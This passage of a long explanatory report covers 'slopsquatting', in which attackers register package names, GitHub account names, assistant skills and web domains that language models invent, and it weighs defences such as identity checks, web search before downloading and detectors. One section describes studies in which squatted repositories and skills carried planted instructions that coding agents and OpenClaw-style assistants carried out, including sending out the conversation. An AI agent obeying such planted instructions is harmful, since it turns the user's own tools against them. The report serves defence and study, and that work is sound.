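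Koi Security's best example is unused-imports. The genuine package, eslint-plugin-unused-imports, adds a feature to ESLint, a program that checks JavaScript code for mistakes. A model could well drop the first part of the name, but so could a person, because ESLint lets programmers use the short form in its settings files. Koi Security doesn't report asking any model for such a package. It says some victims installed PhantomRaven packages on an AI's recommendation, but gives no evidence of how the victims chose them.

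Misal and Raj, of the security company Endor Labs, also call the campaign slopsquatting, but they describe its targets as unclaimed names that projects would plausibly use. Such names needn't come from a language model. For one group of packages, they say the publisher was betting that programmers would leave off the first part of a name. Other packages copied the names of a company's private packages, and Sonatype found one with the version number 99.0.0, which is typical of dependency confusion. The publisher seems to have tried several kinds of name.

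A researcher could test the AI explanation by asking models for ESLint add-ons and counting how often they give the short names. The models would have to predate August 2025, when the campaign began, because newer ones may have learned the names from articles about it.

OSV (2025), a public database of security problems in software, lists unused-imports as malicious, and npm has since blocked the package. Durnas reports that it still had 233 downloads a week in early February 2026. She suggests that AI recommendations, old instructions or other packages that depend on it could explain the downloads. She acknowledges that Aikido can't prove what the publisher intended.

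Koi Security said the packages were stealing passwords and access tokens. Misal and Raj found that the code collected email addresses and details of the victim's computer and build systems, but apparently no passwords or other secrets. In March 2026 the publisher contacted them and denied any malicious intent, saying the data was meant to show companies that they were vulnerable and to support claims for bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of security flaws. By then the publisher had replaced the data-collecting code on one server with a harmless script, and Misal and Raj softened the wording of their report.

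They still had good reasons for doubt. The packages collected much more than a researcher would need to prove that someone had installed them, did not mention research, and came from more than 50 disposable accounts. More packages of the same kind appeared in April. Whatever the motive, the programmers had not agreed to have their details collected.

Such disputes are common. OpenSourceMalware, which tracks malicious packages, says bug bounty researchers accounted for 25 to 41 per cent of the malicious packages entering OSV between October 2024 and January 2025. An OSV listing is therefore more reliable evidence of what a package does than of why someone published it.

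### The flood of August 2026

There is much less doubt about the malware in a flood of npm packages that began in early August 2026. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* describes more than 700 packages that appeared within 48 hours. They secretly downloaded and ran a program that could give an attacker control of the computer. Counts differ because the companies tracked different items. OpenSourceMalware listed 788 packages, Socket's *Flooding Dropper* (2026) counted 789 packages in 865 versions, and Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) counted 846 components.

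The slopsquatting label comes from OpenSourceMalware's headline, but the article says only that the names appear to be either AI slopsquatting or randomly generated. Sonatype's account supports random generation. It describes a program that combined recurring terms, such as "bnpl" (buy now, pay later), with other words, and it doesn't mention language models. Some of the names string together five or six largely unrelated words. A model is unlikely to invent such a name in response to a programmer's question even once, let alone repeatedly.

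The attacker may have used a language model to produce the list of names, but that would not make it slopsquatting, which works only if models give the same names to other people. Some of the packages could instead have been attempts at dependency confusion, since the malware contains references to Russian financial companies and private package names often combine a product with a function. Nobody has confirmed this.

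It is just as unclear how to classify events-channel, an npm package with 168,000 downloads. In an episode of its show, OpenSourceMalware uses the package as an example of attackers exploiting a hallucinated name. But The Hacker News (2026) quotes Paul McCarty, a researcher who speaks for OpenSourceMalware's work, describing it as a typosquat that relies on search engine rankings. It could be both, if models and hurried programmers make the same mistake, but neither account includes a test of a model.

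### How often does anyone register an invented name?

Security companies mostly hear about a package name after something suspicious has happened. Churilov instead started with 2,282 names that models had invented in April 2026 and found in November that 25 of them, or 1.1 per cent, had become real packages in about six months.

An accident let him test whether publishing such names attracts attackers. On 29 April he sent PyPI's security team and Socket a confidential list of the names that all five of his models had invented. The next day he put the same list in his project's public files by mistake. He noticed the mistake on 23 July, but copies stayed online until 7 November, and someone else's copy is still public. He had also printed a few of the names in earlier versions of his study. He had never published the rest of the 2,282.

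If attackers looked for published lists of invented names, we would expect them to register a larger share of those names than of unpublished ones. Churilov, who wrote down his method before he checked the registries, found that 1 of the 104 published names had become a package (1.0 per cent), compared with 24 of the 2,178 unpublished names (1.1 per cent).

Names that every model invents may attract registrations even if nobody publishes them. His main test therefore compared published names with unpublished ones of similar length and frequency, all invented by exactly four models. None of the 87 published names in this comparison had become packages, compared with 2 of the 101 unpublished ones. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.50). The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a registration rate 6.9 percentage points lower among published names to one 2.5 points higher.

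The test could have missed a substantial effect. A study of this size would have had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect if publication had raised the registration rate from 1 to 10.5 per cent, but it would probably have missed a doubling or tripling. The list also reached few people, as far as anyone knows. Users downloaded the archived copy 20 times. And attackers don't need a leaked list if they can get the same names by questioning the models.

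Of the 25 registered names, only one had been published, and it led to an empty package. Of the 24 unpublished names, one led to an empty package whose owner said it was reserving the name, and 22 led to packages containing files, which Churilov did not inspect. The last led to an npm package that npm had replaced with a placeholder. Its malware record dates from after Churilov's experiment, so someone had apparently used the name to publish malware and npm had removed it.

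This is the clearest case of an invented name becoming a malicious package. It does not show that the attacker got the name from a model, or that anyone installed the package because a model recommended it. The other 22 packages could be attacks, defensive registrations or ordinary software whose developers happened to choose an obvious name.

The study did not compare the invented names with equally plausible names that models do not invent, so we can't tell from it whether model inventions attract registrations. If 1 per cent of those other names also became packages within six months, the 25 registrations could be due to the ordinary growth of the registries.

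Churilov also found at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the models he tested suggested them, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI. The registries had removed the malware, but the models still suggested the names. Attackers may have chosen these names because earlier models invented them, or the models may have learned them from web pages and code that mentioned the packages, including warnings about the malware. The attackers and the models may also have followed the same naming conventions. The danger today depends on whether the registry still blocks the name.

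### A cheap attack with few known victims

The main reason to take slopsquatting seriously is that an attacker can repeat it easily, registering many invented names for free. On average, each of the 104 names that all five models invented appeared about once in 7,700 answers. If programmers asked 10 million similar questions a day and installed the package 1 per cent of the time they saw the name (both figures are guesses), each name would bring about 13 installations a day. A single installation on the computer of someone who maintains a popular package could be enough to reach thousands of other computers.

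Victims would also be hard to find, so we would expect to know of fewer than there are. A security company that identifies a malicious package can't see the conversation in which a chatbot recommended it. The programmer may not remember where the name came from, and an agent may have installed the package without anyone noticing.

Even so, the attack has been publicly known since June 2023, and most of the companies looking for examples sell protection against malicious packages, so they have a commercial reason to find some. They have had to rely on cases such as PhantomRaven, in which the link to AI is a guess, and react-codeshift, in which nobody was harmed. None of them has shown that a particular person or company installed malware because a model made up the package's name. Attackers may get better results from other methods, such as taking over a popular package, which reaches everyone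 who updates it rather than only the people who happen to get an invented name in an answer.

The evidence is consistent with slopsquatting being an attack that works but is still rare. The 86,000 PhantomRaven downloads don't show that it has already affected thousands of programmers, because that count includes repeat installations and downloads by scanners and by people who may have typed the short names themselves.

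PyPI and npm could narrow the uncertainty with their logs of failed requests, which Nesbitt and Larson were discussing when they named the attack. If programmers and agents often try to install invented names, the logs should record those attempts. Researchers could compare the requested names with names that models invent, and with similar names that models don't invent. The logs would not show who had used a chatbot, though, and Larson told The Register, in an article that the AI Incident Database reproduces, that it is "likely impossible" to count the attempted installations that hallucinations cause. Nesbitt has heard people call the logs "toxic waste", and the registries have good reason not to publish them because they would also be valuable to attackers.

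## Which other invented names can attackers register?

Attackers can exploit invented package names because anyone can register an unused name, registration is free (Churilov, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*), and models repeat some invented names often enough for attackers to predict them. Other namespaces with these properties are open to the same attack.

### Applying the test

GitHub gives out account names first come, first served. ClawHub, a store of add-ons for the AI assistant OpenClaw, is open to anyone whose GitHub account is old enough, according to OpenClaw. The table shows how the three conditions apply to these and other identifiers.

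| Identifier | Can anyone choose and register an unused one? | Cost | Can an attacker predict what models invent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package name | Yes | Free | Often |
| GitHub account name | Yes | Free | Often, for the owners of new projects |
| ClawHub add-on | Yes, after a waiting period | Free | Often, for certain kinds of name |
| Web domain | Yes | Usually a few dollars a year | Sometimes |
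| Email address at a free provider | Yes | Free | Perhaps, but untested in the studies here |
| Phone number | Seldom | A phone contract | Seldom |
| Court citation | No | Not for sale | Makes no difference |

Attackers can't register invented court citations, because nobody can claim an unused one. Invented phone numbers are mostly poor targets too, because the phone company usually picks the number and an AI's guesses vary too much for any one number to be worth owning.

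A wrong number can be worth obtaining if people reach it through a predictable mistake. In the 1990s an American company obtained the toll-free number that people reached when they dialed a zero instead of the letter O in 1-800-HOLIDAY, the reservation line of the hotel chain Holiday Inn. The company booked rooms for these callers, and a federal appeals court ruled in 1996 that this did not infringe Holiday Inn's trademark. If a chatbot always gave the same unassigned number for a bank, a scammer might make a similar effort to get it.

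### Code repositories

A GitHub repository's full name combines its owner's account name with the project's name. Most people remember only the project's name. Different owners can use the same project name, so an attacker can register an unclaimed account name and put a copy of a popular project there under the same name.

Spira and colleagues call this kind of attack HalluSquatting. To see how often it might work, they gave six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic the names of 15 projects and asked for the command that downloads each one. The models had no web search, and the team repeated each question 100 times. The answers gave the wrong owner 92.4 per cent of the time for the ten projects created in 2025, compared with 0.9 per cent for the five created between 2013 and 2018. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model on the recent projects, was still wrong 72 per cent of the time.

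The five old projects are also among the most popular on GitHub, so the comparison doesn't show how well models do on old projects that few people know. But the age of the training text probably explains most of the gap between old and recent projects, since the only recent projects a model got right were created before its official training cutoff.

Attackers benefit because GitHub publishes a list of trending projects, which shows what many programmers are about to ask for, and because models have the least information about new projects.

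Only some wrong answers are useful to an attacker. In 27 per cent of the answers about recent projects, the owner's account didn't exist, so anyone could have registered it. The share ranged from 2.8 to 58 per cent, depending on the project. Between 34 and 64 per cent of the repository names gave an owner who exists but has nothing to do with the project. An attacker can't register those accounts, but if one happens to contain a project with a similar name, the programmer gets a stranger's code by accident. Some answers gave a placeholder such as "username", which a person would probably notice.

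The models often used the project's name as the owner's name too, which an attacker could guess without querying a model. For five of the ten recent projects, an unregistered account name of this kind was the most common answer, averaging 23 to 35 per cent of answers across the six models. For the other five, the most common answer was either correct or named an existing account, and the first unregistered name ranked between seventh and tenth, so squatting on those projects would bring in much less traffic.

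Models also produce the same repository name less often than these examples suggest. They produced 1,616 different names, and only 18 of the names an attacker could register came from more than one model.

The same mistakes occur in working products. The team gave Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, 500 requests to download the ten recent projects, and recorded its commands without running them. About 11 per cent of the requests produced the right repository, 26 per cent produced an owner name that anyone could register, and 21 per cent produced a wrong repository that already existed. The rest produced no usable command. Agents that searched the web first did much better, which the next section covers.

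### Add-ons for personal assistants

OpenClaw is a free assistant that people run on their own computers and connect to services such as WhatsApp and Slack. Users can add abilities by asking it to install skills, and ClawHub offered more than 56,000 at the time of the study. Each skill has a title for people to read and a unique short name that the installer uses.

When a programmer asks for a GitHub project without naming its owner, the model has to fill in the owner. In the ClawHub tests, Spira and colleagues gave the assistant the skill's title, and it still asked for the wrong skill. Sometimes it dropped a word. In other cases it followed the usual convention and shortened the title to a name in lower-case letters and hyphens, but the skill's developer had registered a different name. A person could easily make the second mistake.

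One of the skills had 212,000 installs. The researchers tried to install it 40 times, using four models, and never got the right one. In 38 of those attempts, the assistant used the same wrong name, which nobody had registered until the researchers did so for the test.

Across 14 skills, 127 of 140 attempts (91 per cent) led to a name that an attacker could have registered. The team chose skills whose names had features that had already caused mistakes, so a random sample of ClawHub skills would probably give a much lower figure.

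Three of the 14 skills had documentation in Chinese, and the assistant got all three wrong every time. When the researchers searched ClawHub in English for these skills, none appeared in the first ten results, so searching would not have helped the assistant correct its errors. An attacker could describe a fake version in English and have it rank above the real skill.

### Web addresses

In mid-2025, Netcraft asked models for login pages in ordinary ways, for example as someone who had lost a bookmark. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, reported the test on 3 July in *Experts Warn of New Phishing Threats Using LLMs* (2025). The models gave 97 domains, of which 33 were wrong, and 5 of those 33 (15 per cent) belonged to unrelated businesses. The share of wrong domains that were registered is higher, because some of the others were parked.

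Netcraft concludes that more than one in three users could end up on a site that the brand doesn't own. The test can't support this, because it counted each different domain once, however often the model gave it. Suppose a model gives a bank's real domain 99 times and an invented one once. This method would count half of its domains as wrong, though 99 per cent of users would reach the bank. The share of users at risk is probably well below a third, but the published figures don't allow a better estimate.

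Netcraft also says, without giving figures, that credit unions and regional banks fared worse than global brands. That fits the theory that models invent facts when the real ones seldom appear in their training text.

Unit 42 published a much larger test on 30 June 2026 and named the registration of invented domains "phantom squatting". Its software asked two small, inexpensive models 685,339 questions about 913 brands at three levels of randomness. Overall, 37 per cent of the addresses they gave led nowhere. The share was 43 per cent at the highest randomness setting and 33 to 35 per cent at the other two. We would expect a lower share from everyday questions, because many of the test questions assumed that a portal or service existed, such as an administrative dashboard for a postal marketplace, and so invited the model to supply an address.

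Security systems had already flagged 13,229 of the 2.1 million addresses as malicious. Unit 42 describes these as hallucinated too, but a model could have learned a malicious address from its training text, especially if the site had been online for years.

Unit 42 counts roughly 250,000 unregistered domains, which is hard to reconcile with its own breakdown. It classifies only 10.8 per cent of the dead addresses, about 87,600, as being on unregistered domains, and 87,600 addresses can't contain 250,000 different domains. It describes the rest as made-up pages or subdomains of sites that exist, but one of its examples is a subdomain of a domain that nobody had registered at the time, so some of the rest probably belong in the unregistered group. The number of domains that attackers can register could be well below 250,000.

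The report describes five invented domains that attackers registered 23 to 51 days after the models produced them. Besides the fake postal marketplace, one domain hosted a site that copied another postal service's branding and offered a malicious Android app. Two others imitated sports betting companies and targeted customers in Bangladesh. The same person registered both within 18 minutes of each other.

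These attacks were real, but as with the marketplace, nothing shows that the attackers got the names from a model. Unit 42 doesn't compare the domains with equally plausible ones that the models didn't produce, or identify a victim who got one of the addresses from a chatbot.

A company could register the domains that AI models are likely to invent for its brand. Netcraft considers this impractical because the possible variations are endless. But even if all 250,000 domains on Unit 42's list are real, that is about 270 per brand, which would cost $2,700 a year at $10 each. A large bank could easily afford that, though a credit union might not. New questions or new models would also produce more names. Unit 42 instead watches for registrations of the domains on its list, and it detected the fake marketplace's domain on the day the attacker registered it.

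Attackers can also plant a name of their own instead of waiting for a model to invent one. Netcraft describes a fake online service that was aimed at programmers working with the cryptocurrency network Solana and sent their payments to the attacker. The attacker promoted it with tutorials, forum answers and dozens of GitHub projects, apparently so that AI coding tools would learn to recommend it. At least five programmers copied the code into their own public projects, some of which show signs of AI-assisted coding.

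### When an agent reads the attacker's file

In ordinary slopsquatting, the attacker has to get code to run on the victim's computer, but an attack on an AI agent can succeed if the agent just reads a file. A language model receives its user's request and the contents of a file or web page as one sequence of text, so it can mistake a sentence in that content for an instruction to follow. Security researchers call this prompt injection. If the agent can run commands, a written instruction in a project's introductory file can have the same effect as malicious code.

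Attackers have usually delivered malicious instructions to agents by email or calendar invitation, one victim at a time. They could also post the instructions online, but few agents will visit an obscure page, and breaking into a popular one is difficult. Squatting on invented names avoids both problems, because when people ask for a popular project, their agents go to the attacker's copy. Skills are an especially valuable target. *ClawdPwned*, a study of malicious instructions on ClawHub, warns that a compromised skill could collect credit card numbers and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets.

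Spira and colleagues tested the whole sequence on six coding assistants. They registered an account name that models often invented as the owner of one popular project, and put a harmless copy of the project there. They then planted instructions in the downloaded copy on their own test machine. They counted an attempt as a success if the assistant fetched the wrong copy and carried out the instructions, either by running a planted script or by misusing one of its own tools.

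The success rate ranged from 20 per cent, in one test each of Cursor and Gemini CLI, to 65 per cent in Windsurf. Some assistants read the planted file as soon as they downloaded the project. Others, including Cursor and Windsurf, read it only after the user asked a harmless question, such as how to run the project.

The team also used a skill to test the attack on OpenClaw and two similar assistants, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw. Success rates ranged from 40 to 100 per cent. The lowest rate was for OpenClaw running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Codex, which fetched the wrong skill in all ten attempts but ran the planted code in only four. It was the only model that fully inspected the skill's scripts first, and it sometimes refused to run them. But when the planted instructions used the assistant's existing tools to send out the conversation, the model did not block them, and the attack worked in all ten attempts.

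These percentages are rough. The team made 20 attempts in each test of a coding assistant. The 95 per cent confidence interval is therefore about 43 to 82 per cent for Windsurf, and 8 to 42 per cent for a result of 20 per cent. Ten successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate as low as 72 per cent.

The choice of target matters more. All the coding tests used the same project, and on average 51 to 57 per cent of the models' answers named the invented owner that the team had registered for it. For the ten recent projects in the larger experiment, no single answer made up more than 35 per cent on average, so the same attack would probably succeed less often on a typical new project.

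Spira and colleagues describe their findings as a lower bound on the danger because other agents and websites are probably vulnerable too. That may be true of the number of products at risk, but it doesn't make the success rates a lower bound. Because the team uploaded only harmless copies, the tests didn't show whether GitHub or ClawHub would have detected a malicious one. The companies have since replaced many of the models, and newer ones may search more often or be harder to deceive. The study's title refers to botnets, networks of hijacked computers, but the team attacked only its own machines.

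### How the companies responded

Most of the companies that Spira and colleagues contacted said the problem fell outside their bug bounty programs. GitHub said that creating repositories under available names is expected behavior and that the risk comes from models and agents. Anthropic said the report concerned a model's output in other companies' products. Cursor, OpenAI and xAI also pointed to exclusions in their programs, though xAI's safety team later accepted the report for evaluation.

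OpenClaw closed the report because its security policy treats a skill as trusted once the user has installed it. This is a weak answer because the user asked for a different skill. NanoClaw replied that the attack stays inside the isolated environment each agent runs in. This isolation protects the rest of the computer, but NanoClaw accepts that an attacker who controls an agent can take any data the agent can reach.

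A company that refuses a reward may still fix the problem. Google passed the report to its product team, and Cline, another coding assistant, said it would consider warnings. ClawHub, which gave the most specific reply, agreed that invented identifiers are a risk. It said it was considering whether to reserve the names most likely to be confused, check new names against existing ones, and have agents confirm a skill's details before installing it.

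ClawHub also argued that registering a name isn't enough for an attack, because ClawHub scans skills for malicious content. OpenClaw's *Publishing* says that a new release stays hidden until it passes automated security checks. These checks should stop some attacks, but Spira and colleagues cite research in which simple techniques got past such scanners, and another study that found 824 malicious skills on ClawHub. Scanning for malicious content also doesn't test whether a skill is the one the user wanted.

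GitHub prohibits people from holding account names they don't use, and it bans deceptively similar names as impersonation. But it applies these rules after registration, and an attacker who uploads a working copy of a project is using the account. If the project's real developers want the name, GitHub will consider releasing it only in response to a valid trademark complaint. The developers can't safely reserve the name in advance, because the rule against unused accounts applies to them too.

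Spira and colleagues suggest that GitHub could register the likely wrong names itself and redirect visitors to the real project. They also suggest requiring every project name to be unique across the site. That would stop this attack, but it would disrupt ordinary work, because programmers routinely copy a project into their own accounts under the same name to improve it.

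## Does checking that an identifier exists prevent the harm?

An existence check catches invented identifiers that lead nowhere, but not a made-up phone number that reaches a stranger or a made-up package name that an attacker has registered, because both exist. Catching those takes an identity check, which tests whether the identifier leads to what the user asked for.

| Wrong identifier | Existence check | Identity check |
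|---|---|---|
| Fernando's phone number, which Gemini gave as a pharmacy's | Passes: the phone rings | Fails: the man who answers has nothing to do with the pharmacy |
| The npm package unused-imports, before npm blocked it | Passes: npm has a package with that name | Fails: the genuine add-on has a longer name |
| *Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp.*, 738 F.2d 1153 (11th Cir. 1984) | Passes: a decision begins on that page | Fails: the decision is *Gibbs v. Maxwell House* |

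An existence check misses invented identifiers that happen to match real ones, so its value depends on how common those matches are. In the experiment by Linardon and colleagues, a link checker would have caught only 12 of the 33 DOIs that GPT-4o gave for nonexistent publications.

### Checking and guessing again

Suppose a chatbot gives out 1,000 American phone numbers and has made up 100 of them. If 58 of those belong to phone customers, removing the 42 dead numbers lowers the share of wrong numbers from 10 per cent to about 6 per cent. This saves some users a wasted call, but it doesn't reduce the unwanted calls to the other 58 numbers.

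The check could even make matters worse if the chatbot replaces each dead number with new guesses until one passes, because all 100 made-up numbers would then belong to somebody. Likewise, a coding tool that retries until the registry recognizes a package name will end up with a package that exists, regardless of who owns it.

An existence check can also go out of date. A check in October 2025 would have found no package called react-codeshift, but by late January 2026 Eriksen had registered the name, and a command to install it would have succeeded.

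### Searching before downloading

A web search can work as an identity check, because the results usually show who runs a project and what it does. Spira and colleagues tested this in Cursor CLI, the command-line version of the coding assistant. They made 1,500 requests for five projects, using three models and up to nine phrasings, and got a usable repository name from 1,381. The names were right 93.4 per cent of the time when the assistant searched first (877 of 939), but wrong 99.1 per cent of the time when it did not (438 of 442).

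The assistant chose when to search, so the two groups of requests may have differed in other ways, but those differences can hardly explain such a large gap. The results for Gemini CLI show a similar pattern. It searched in 74 of its 500 attempts to download recent projects and found the right repository in 53 of them. It did not find the right repository in any of the 426 attempts where it didn't search.

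Small changes in wording affected whether the assistant searched. When asked to clone a project (download a copy), Gemini 3 Flash searched 99 per cent of the time and was wrong 12 per cent of the time. When asked to print the command for cloning it, Gemini searched 2 per cent of the time and was wrong 98 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched more often when asked to print the command, so users can't count on any particular wording to trigger a search. Spira and colleagues suggest that developers change the download tool so that it fetches nothing until the agent has searched.

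Even a search would not have been enough for one of the five projects, which shares its name with others. Gemini 3 Flash searched every time it had to clone this project but still chose the wrong repository in 11 of 20 attempts. A search can't show which project the user means, so the agent would have to list the candidates and ask the user to choose.

The team hadn't registered any of the wrong names for this comparison, so the search results contained no fake copies from the experiment. Search may work less well against an attacker who promotes a fake, as the owner of the fake Solana service did.

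### Detecting suspicious packages

Registries publish details such as a package's age, publisher and earlier releases, which a careful programmer might check before installing it. Some tools check these details automatically. Raj and Sahu's software first checks whether a package exists on PyPI. If it does, a classifier (a program that learns from labeled examples) evaluates it using ten clues.

Half of the names that the software flagged in Raj and Sahu's August 2026 test already existed on PyPI, and they conclude that an existence check would have missed half of the danger. But the classifier had only judged these packages to be suspicious lookalikes, and most of these flags were probably false alarms. Raj and Sahu did not inspect all of the packages by hand or show that any was malicious.

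An attacker could probably fool the classifier easily. Two clues, whether PyPI lists a maintainer and whether it lists a GitHub link, account for 82 per cent of the weight in its decisions. A simple rule based on those two clues did as well as the full classifier, though some of the test sets contained only two invented names. Anyone can add a GitHub link, and Raj and Sahu did not test the classifier against an attacker who had added one. They also warn that it may flag new but genuine packages for months.

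A detector can express this kind of doubt as a probability. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, start from their own judgment of how suspicious each clue is. For example, they give a package a 30 per cent chance of being a problem if somebody registered it in the past 180 days and it names no author. They treat this estimate as if they had already seen ten such packages, three bad and seven good. If reviewers then find s more bad ones and f more good ones, the estimate becomes

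(3 + s) / (10 + s + f)

After 20 false alarms and no confirmed problems, it would fall from 30 to 10 per cent. A company can then set its own thresholds, for example blocking packages above 90 per cent and having a person review those above 20 per cent.

Hillah and colleagues tested the detector on 1,734 pieces of code from six models. The clues about age and authorship added ten flags, all at 30 per cent, to those from the registry lookup. The ten flags came from only two packages. The researchers do not judge either to be malicious, and one had already had 18 releases. The prompts had asked for both packages by name, so the models had not invented them. The test therefore shows that the detector flags young packages, but not that it detects slopsquatting.

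The extra flags lowered precision, the share of flags that were correct, from 95.6 to 91.5 per cent. Recall, the share of nonexistent packages that the detector caught, stayed at 88.1 per cent. Both results are expected because the researchers counted every package on PyPI as genuine, so a flag on an existing package always counted as a mistake, even if the package was a trap.

*ConfuGuard* (Jiang, Çakar and colleagues, 2025) describes software in commercial use that looks for packages with names similar to popular ones, then examines each package's purpose, maintainers, update history and documentation. The paper reports that these extra checks cut the false positive rate from 77 to 13 per cent, although in its test data the software wrongly flagged 72 of 463 harmless packages, or about 16 per cent. The checks take about 6.8 seconds per package, compared with 0.12 seconds for an older tool.

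Over three months, analysts at a security company confirmed that 301 of the packages it had flagged were threats and labeled 1,260 as false positives. Jiang and colleagues say there were so many false positives mainly because it is hard to confirm a threat in a package that doesn't contain malware yet. False alarms can also harm publishers. One of the company's customers complained that a flag on its package had damaged its reputation.

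ConfuGuard would probably miss many slopsquatting packages because it looks for names that imitate popular ones, and many invented names don't resemble those. Attackers can also fake some of the evidence it uses. Jiang and colleagues cite research on fake popularity ratings and acknowledge that a dishonest description could mislead the language model that helps judge each package.

### Waiting periods, lockfiles and approved lists

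Some installers can refuse any release less than a set number of days old. This gives security companies time to find malware before it reaches the programmer, but it also delays urgent security fixes.

Attackers can also wait before adding malware. Jiang and colleagues examined 240 malicious npm packages with confusing names and estimated that 32 (13.3 per cent) contained no malware until at least five days after their first release. A rule that blocked packages less than five days old would not have stopped these. A rule that blocks recent releases is stronger, because the version with the malware is new even if the package is not. But this rule also fails if the package downloads its harmful code from the publisher's server during installation, as the PhantomRaven packages did, because the publisher can then change the code without issuing a new release.

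A lockfile records the exact version of every package a project uses, usually with a digital fingerprint of its contents. Other programmers who install from the lockfile get the same files, even if someone has since published a malicious update. But if an attacker already owns an invented name when an agent first adds it, the lockfile records the attacker's package and everyone on the team installs it. The lockfile can still help a reviewer, because the new package appears as a change to the file.

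Companies can also keep a private registry that contains only approved packages. An invented name then fails to install unless someone has approved it, even if an attacker has registered it publicly. This is probably the strongest of these protections, but programmers have to wait while someone examines each new package. It also works only if the reviewer checks that the package is the right one, not just that it exists on PyPI.

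### Checking court citations

Courts and lawyers can do a simple identity check by comparing the name in a citation with the name of the case at that volume and page. Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup API* (2024) describes a tool that makes this easier by extracting citations from up to about 50 pages of text and matching them to decisions in CourtListener, the organization's free database. The database covered nearly ten million citations when the tool came out and now covers 18.1 million, according to Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API*.

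An existence check catches more invented court citations than you might expect given how few empty pages law reports have, because databases generally list a decision under its first page. Of the 12 invented citations that people traced in *Mata* and *Ex parte Lee*, nine point to the middle of a decision, so a search by first page would probably find nothing. The other three, including *Holliday*, would pass unless someone compared the case names.

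Searching for a case by name alone isn't enough either. The Texas State Law Library's *Legal FAQs* lists the case name among the things to search for in a case law database, but ChatGPT attached the name of a real case, *Zicherman*, to another decision's citation. A reader therefore has to check that the name and the citation lead to the same case.

Comparing names automatically also produces false alarms. LawSites' *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, a Fail-Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025) describes a test of a commercial checker that uses CourtListener. The checker caught the citations the reviewer had made up, but it rejected real ones because the brief abbreviated the parties' names. For real cases with only a Westlaw number, it gave the same "not found" message as for the made-up ones.

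Liu and colleagues built a more thorough checker, an agent that searches legal databases and the web and reads the decisions it finds. Running on GPT-5, it caught 82.8 per cent of the errors in their test excerpts, but only 47.6 per cent of the passages it flagged were wrong. The team had altered half of the test excerpts. Most real briefs contain a smaller share of errors, so an even larger share of the agent's flags would be false alarms.

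Missing records cause some of these false alarms. The test included 129 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup did not find. The agent wrongly flagged 24.0 per cent of them with GPT-5 and 65.9 per cent with the smaller Qwen3.5. GPT-5 more often looked for other evidence before deciding.

The agent did much better on the errors that matter most here. In their shorter account, Liu and colleagues report that it caught 97.1 per cent of the citations that paired one case's name with another's number. It also caught all the nonexistent citations, though the team had given these implausible numbers. A database lookup can expose both kinds of error, but finding a false quotation or a misdescribed ruling requires checking the text of the decision. The agent caught only 18.2 per cent of wrong page references within a decision, because free databases often lack the official page numbers.

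Thorough checking is also slow. The agent averaged 16.9 steps per excerpt and reached its 30-step limit on 36.7 per cent of them, although a typical excerpt cites only two cases. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected has more than 1,000 citations.

### Phone numbers and payments

The best identity check for a phone number is usually to find it on the organization's own website. Finding it on some other web page isn't enough, because most of the wrong numbers in Seer Interactive's test probably came from bad listings. A developer could have a chatbot give out customer service numbers only when they appear on the company's own site. That would have prevented the calls to Fernando, provided the pharmacy's site listed the right number.

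The user or chatbot must also check that the website belongs to the company. A search can lead to a fake site, as when Perplexity recommended a copy of the Wells Fargo login page. Bank customers can avoid the search by using the number on the back of their card, and other people can take the web address from an old bill or contract. If the official site lists no number, the company may not offer phone support, and the chatbot should say so instead of looking elsewhere. But this restriction would make chatbots less useful for reaching small businesses that have no website.

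Banks can check identity more directly because they know who owns each account. In 2020, British banks began comparing the name a payer enters with the account holder's name, and banks in the euro area have had to offer a similar check since October 2025. This check could catch a payment that an agent is about to send to a real account number taken from the wrong invoice, an error that the check digits in an IBAN would miss. It also gives false warnings, for example when a company trades under one name and holds its account under another.

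### What registries can block

Registries can stop attackers from claiming some invented names. PyPI keeps a list of names that nobody can register. It also treats names as the same if they differ only in capital letters or certain punctuation, so an attacker can't register such a variant of an existing package's name.

On npm, an organization can own a scope, a prefix for its package names, and nobody else can publish under it. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* gives the example of a package that Claude Haiku 4.5 invented in the scope of OpenTelemetry, a software-monitoring project. That scope already contains 170 packages, and only its owners could publish a package under the invented name. PyPI has no scopes, so Python programmers don't have this protection.

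When npm removes a malicious package, it can put a harmless holding page in its place so that attackers can't reuse the name. The name still passes an existence check, and Churilov's study includes 13 such names.

Churilov sent PyPI's security team and Socket the first version of his list of names that all five models had given, and asked which ones an outsider could register. Socket ruled out 6 of the 18 npm names. Four were in a scope that belongs to the makers of Ember, a toolkit for building websites, one was already a published package, and one was a holding page. PyPI's team said its rules left 41 of the Python names open, but didn't say which ones. The list had 109 Python names by Churilov's original count and 121 by his later one, so PyPI would have refused more than 60 per cent of them.

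An attacker could therefore have registered about 53 of the names. The total may be lower, because Churilov has since removed names he had wrongly counted as invented. Nobody has repeated the PyPI review for the corrected list.

### Registering names to protect people

Researchers sometimes register an invented name before an attacker can, as Eriksen did with react-codeshift. This works well for a single name already in many projects. It is much less practical for the 2,282 names that Churilov's five models invented, let alone the 205,474 in the 2024 study, and new models will invent others.

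An empty package can also hide the programmer's mistake. Before anyone registers the name, the install command fails and the programmer learns that something is wrong. Once an empty package is registered under that name, the installation succeeds and the name passes an existence check, so the programmer may not notice the mistake until the code fails to run. A package that stops the installation with a clear warning would be safer.

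Spira and colleagues avoided this problem in most of their ClawHub tests by publishing copies of the genuine skills under the wrong names, so that anyone who installed one by mistake got the functions they wanted. They removed the copies when the study ended, which would have made the names available to attackers again unless ClawHub reserved them. Keeping the copies would have meant updating them whenever the originals changed.

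Outsiders also can't easily tell a protective registration from an attack, because an attacker could claim to be reserving the name too. PyPI's rules let administrators remove empty packages that only hold a name, so a researcher's reservation may not last.

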